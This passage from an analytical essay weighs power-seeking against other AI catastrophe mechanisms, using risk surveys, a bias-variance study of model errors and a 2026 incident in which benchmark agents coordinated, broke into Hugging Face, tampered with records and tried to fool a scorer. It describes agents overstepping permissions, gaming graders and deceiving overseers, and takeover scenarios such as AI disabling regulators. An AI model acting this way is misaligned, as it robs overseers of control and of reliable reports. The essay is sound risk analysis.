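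One of the DeepMind researchers later wrote that they still endorsed the scheme and used it in talks. They were still unsure how likely language models were to become deceptive in the way the consensus view describes, compared with other sources of risk.

Sam Clarke's tree of AI risks puts power-seeking AI on its own branch. On other branches, AI could make other dangers worse, for example by helping people build deadly technologies, making wars more likely, or damaging people's ability to judge what is true. AI might also leave humanity stuck in a state far short of what it could achieve. Clarke called the tree a quick attempt and didn't consider it fully satisfying.

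The tree has no branch for misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. One commenter welcomed this, saying that people often mistake concerns about AI for concerns about such systems. But the tree then has no obvious place for an AI that wrongly certifies its successor as safe because it has learned to please reviewers. The branch about judging what is true comes closest, though this AI has a fault of its own that better alignment could fix.

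80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, now puts more emphasis on power-seeking as a concern. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who co-wrote its current article, says the article focuses entirely on power-seeking, whereas the 2022 version named it as the main concern but didn't focus on it entirely. 80,000 Hours makes an argument much like Carlsmith's and calls the evidence "far from definitive".

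The article's last main claim is that the problem is neglected and that work on it could make progress. That is a reason to choose a career working on it, but not to classify other dangers under it. The 80,000 Hours website lists power-seeking AI and extreme concentration of power as core problems, and lists gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse separately as emerging priorities.

### Surveys and odds

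Researchers did not always agree that power-seeking was the most likely route. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance about several ways that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, including a superintelligent AI, both halves of *What failure looks like*, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. They answered in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the survey reflects earlier opinion.

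In the discussion of the DeepMind scheme, one of its authors, speaking only for himself, gave a much more confident judgement. He put the odds at about 20 to 1, or roughly 95%, that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception by an AI. He also thought that if people could prevent the deceptive cases, the chance of a catastrophe without deception would be fairly low.

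He was answering a commenter who found the power-seeking story needlessly complicated. The commenter argued that training on human approval already rewards misleading answers, so an AI could deceive its users without any long-term plan, and that a story with fewer assumptions should get more probability. The DeepMind researcher replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is that doom happens, which helps nobody. He considered a detail useful if it covers much of the risk and suggests what to do about it. For example, if an AI represents somewhere in its workings that its developers wouldn't want what it is doing, people can try to extract that information.

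This is a good reason to study deception even if 20 to 1 is too high. But it doesn't show how likely the alternatives are, and a detail that makes research easier can draw attention away from cases that are harder to study. The odds also concern deception, which isn't quite the same as power-seeking, since an AI that flatters its users deceives them without gaining anything.

### Damage that works against its repair

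Carlsmith wrote his report about power-seeking rather than misalignment in general, partly because ordinary damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is dangerous and hard to clean up, but unlike a power-seeking AI, it doesn't try to spread or avoid the people cleaning it up.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. A chemical leak that has to get past all of them does so once in a thousand cases. An AI that can try each safeguard 20 times has a much better chance:

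Chance of passing one safeguard = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Chance of passing all three = 0.88³ ≈ 68%

These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts. If people have a 50% chance of catching the AI after each failure and switch it off when they do, its chance of passing all three drops to about 0.6%. When an AI keeps trying, noticing its attempts can reduce the risk more than making the safeguards slightly stronger. This supports giving power-seeking special attention, because an AI may learn from its failures, which engineers don't usually have to consider when they estimate the risk of a chemical leak.

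Another advantage of making power-seeking the central category is that many different wrong goals could lead to it, so developers could guard against it without knowing which wrong goal an AI had. Philosophers dispute how many goals make extreme power-seeking worthwhile, but guarding against it is useful even if only some do.

### Harm without a plot

A defence designed to catch plotting could fail against an AI that isn't plotting. The crop-breeding AI would pass a test for hidden ambitions because it has none, and people would find its fault only by examining its recommendations.

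Some cases of gradual disempowerment are even harder to catch this way. Officials might hand their work to AI because it is cheaper, without any system steering them towards it. There would then be no forbidden access or secret reasoning to detect.

Competition could also produce something like power-seeking without any AI planning it. The commenter who preferred the simpler story pointed out that companies will use AI to run many large systems because it is profitable. If AI systems that gain influence by misleading people make more money, companies will tend to keep them and drop the others. An AI might then acquire habits that increase its control without working out that control is useful. Competition rules or audits of AI behavior might catch this, while a search for secret plans could miss it.

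Those who treat power-seeking as the central category could reply that harm becomes permanent only if something stops people from repairing it. When an AI gives bad advice, for example, the advice fails, and people notice and change course. On this view, the other mechanisms cause accidents that become existential catastrophes only through power-seeking.

The reply holds in many cases. If people survive with working institutions and want to change things, the most obvious reason they might never be able to is that a powerful AI keeps preventing it. But extinction is permanent whatever caused it. If an AI killed everyone by heating the planet while building factories, the loss would be permanent without the AI having to resist anyone afterwards. Survivors could also be unable to recover because they had lost the necessary skills, farmland or economic strength, even if no AI was preventing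 them.

Lock-in is a less clear case of power-seeking. The AI that enforces the hundred governments' treaty resists a vote against the rule, but it never tries to extend its control beyond the one subject it was given. This is power-seeking if the AI keeps control of that subject because control helps it enforce the rule. It could also stop the governments from changing the rule without reasoning about power, by treating every vote against the rule as a breach.

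### Systematic and random errors

The power-seeking story also assumes that an AI would pursue its wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail in this way or fail more randomly. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other when it does the same task again. The share of error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

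Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

In a simple example, the right dose of a medicine is 10 milligrams and three models each answer the question many times.

| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 and 16, equally often | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 and 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

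The first and third models have the same total error, but the first gives the same overdose every time, while the third is unpredictable. Hägele and colleagues used versions of this calculation suited to multiple-choice questions and coding tests.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually running each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. Difficult questions need more reasoning, which could explain part of this. But even on the same question, more of the error was random in a model's longer attempts than in its shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

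Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. Among Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became more systematic with size, while errors on the hardest ones became more random, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for before they learned to move towards it reliably.

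Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, a classification centred on power-seeking would give too little space to failures that neither people nor the AI intended.

One objection is that varied results don't show that an AI lacks a stable goal. A chess player who blunders differently in every game still wants to win. Similarly, an AI that tried to escape by a different method on each attempt could vary widely in what it did while keeping the same goal. The study measures variation in answers and test results, so it can't easily distinguish such an AI from one without a stable goal.

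Random failures can also be dangerous if AI systems run often enough. If an AI tried to seize a server in one run out of 10,000, and a company ran it a million times a day, it would make about 100 attempts daily.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what people wanted. They believe the second source hardly affected their tasks, which had clear right answers. But where developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that this source of error will come to dominate as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. An AI that reliably hides complaints to keep crime figures low would be a systematic failure of this kind.

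Averaging can also reduce random error. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging four answers from the second model in the table would cut its variance from 4 to 1 but wouldn't change its bias. The researchers note that an AI acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again. But they expect other ways of correcting mistakes to reduce variance similarly.

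### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a test of these ideas on real systems. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave each other messages.

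The fullest account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and many had been given impossible tasks.

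METR found that the agents had already worked out a way to produce the answers, though early accounts assumed they were looking for them. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Most of their joint work went into ways of fooling this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

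The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which would be surprising if each agent cared only about staying switched on and scoring well.

The incident fits poorly with the idea that long tasks mostly produce random failures. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, and they kept working towards the same aim for days. Some coordinated others and repeated each other's results, and this checking may have corrected errors that would have derailed a single agent. The incident doesn't contradict the measurements by Hägele and colleagues, who tested older models that worked alone, but it shows that AI systems can pursue an unwanted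 aim over a long period.

According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. As they put in more reasoning effort, some took increasingly risky routes. In the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models also broke the rules much more often when the official procedure didn't work.

Commentators disagreed about what to call the incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, blamed a sloppy test and argued that no agent had gone rogue, because the systems were built to break into computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Both can be true, because a badly built test can reveal a real fault in the AI. Newport wrote before METR had described the agents' coordination and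 their interest in deceiving the scorer, which are harder to explain as ordinary test-taking.

*The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* reports a distinction between misaligned means and misaligned ends. On this reading, the agents' only goal was to complete their tasks, but they used forbidden methods. It also reports researcher Herbie Bradley's view that gaming a reward doesn't imply the more dangerous tendencies that instrumental convergence predicts, such as resisting correction.

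Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* answers that misalignment was always going to look like an AI doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted, as the paperclip AI does in Bostrom's thought experiment. So an assigned goal doesn't make an AI safe if the AI will do anything to achieve it. The piece does accept a difference between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control.

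### Access for a narrow task

Whether the agents were seeking power depends partly on which features of power-seeking one considers. METR's findings allow a rough comparison.

| Feature | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Gaining access they weren't given | Broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own systems |
| Building up abilities useful for many tasks | Built shared tools and found better ways to reach the internet |
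| Wanting control for some purpose beyond the test | METR's account describes no such purpose |
| Deceiving people to avoid being stopped | Tampered with some records, but their stated aim was to fool the scorer |
| Fighting to keep access | When Hugging Face cut them off, some simply waited or told the others |

The first two rows describe a limited form of power-seeking. It would be odd to deny this on the grounds that the agents had a narrow goal, since the freight AI's only goal, good delivery records, is also narrow.

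A narrow task changes how much power is worth having and for how long. An agent that wants to pass a test this week gains little from controlling a country next year. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents failed to find a connection to their test, although METR says the coordinator might have run out of time. Losing interest would fit a limited goal better than a general wish for control. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post about the incident, argues that the agents' narrow focus on whoever was grading them led them to seek more capabilities.

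However, a narrow task doesn't necessarily limit how far an agent will go. If the task is impossible and the agent won't give up, it can always look for clues in another system. The danger would also grow if the task lasted longer or if people got in its way. The agents tampered with the same records that human investigators later read, even though the agents were thinking about a machine.

METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or what happened after 13 July, when, by OpenAI's account, agents compromised more of its infrastructure. So the evidence that the agents had no larger ambition comes only from what they wrote while reasoning over a few days. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to go through the records.

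One of METR's investigators, speaking for herself, thought the incident was more than halfway from the reward gaming of six months before to a takeover. She worried that similar agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring later models into it. To do this, they would have to care about deceiving people for a long time, which these agents apparently didn't. But nobody knows how much training would have to change to produce agents that did.

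The DeepMind scheme would classify the incident as power-seeking. Over a thousand agents interacted, but the incident wouldn't fall under the interaction of many systems because people didn't depend on the agents and could switch them off. Clarke's tree would also put it on the power-seeking branch. Both classifications are reasonable, but neither records that the agents wanted the access only for a test, which matters most for judging what they might do next.

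### Three arrangements

If power-seeking is the central category, the other mechanisms are treated as routes to it, consequences of it or secondary concerns. This suits an organisation that has to choose one problem, and it directs attention to AI systems that could defeat every other defence. But it makes flawed advice and the gradual loss of human influence look less important before anyone has compared how likely they are. It also encourages people to attribute hidden ambitions to an AI system that caused an accident, so that the accident fits the category.

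In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes another classification centred on power. He defines a misaligned coalition as a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, which could include a terrorist group or a company that breaks the law. An AI that recruits human officials fits this scheme better than one that separates human threats from AI threats. But the scheme combines misuse with misalignment, and it still has no place for an AI that gives bad advice without seeking anything.

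Six equal categories avoid these problems and make each defence easier to find, but they can hide what several mechanisms have in common. They would count factories that overheat the planet because nobody set a limit as the same mechanism as factories whose AI falsifies temperature readings to stay open, even though stopping the second requires people to expect resistance.

A third possibility is to treat power-seeking as a feature that a mechanism may have. The table shows what difference it makes.

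| Mechanism | Without power-seeking | With power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Doesn't apply, because the AI seizes power | The AI gains control of armies and power grids |
| Killing people as a precaution | Rare, because the AI usually kills to protect its control | The AI kills people who could switch it off |
| Destruction as a side effect | Industry grows because nobody set a limit | The AI disables the regulator's power to close factories |
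| Flawed advice and research | An AI trained to please reports that a new model is safe | An AI hides the new model's faults so that the model can escape |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Managers hand over work because AI is cheaper | An AI persuades managers to give it control of budgets |
| Lock-in of misaligned values | Chatbots repeat people's opinions until they harden | An AI blocks a vote to keep its authority |

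For finding defences, it works best to ask first how the harm would happen, and then whether an AI would be working to gain or keep control along the way. If it wouldn't, ordinary inspection, independent checks and limits on growth have a good chance of working, provided people apply them in time. If it would, these measures have to work against an AI that looks for their weaknesses, and people also need to monitor it and be able to shut it down.

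Power-seeking would still deserve more effort than any other single feature, because it can weaken every defence at once. The arrangement is less helpful for dividing the rest of the effort, which depends on how often each mechanism would occur without power-seeking. The DeepMind researcher's 20 to 1 ratio would leave little for the cases without deception. Someone who thought gradual disempowerment or flawed safety research was more likely would use the same table but divide the effort very differently.
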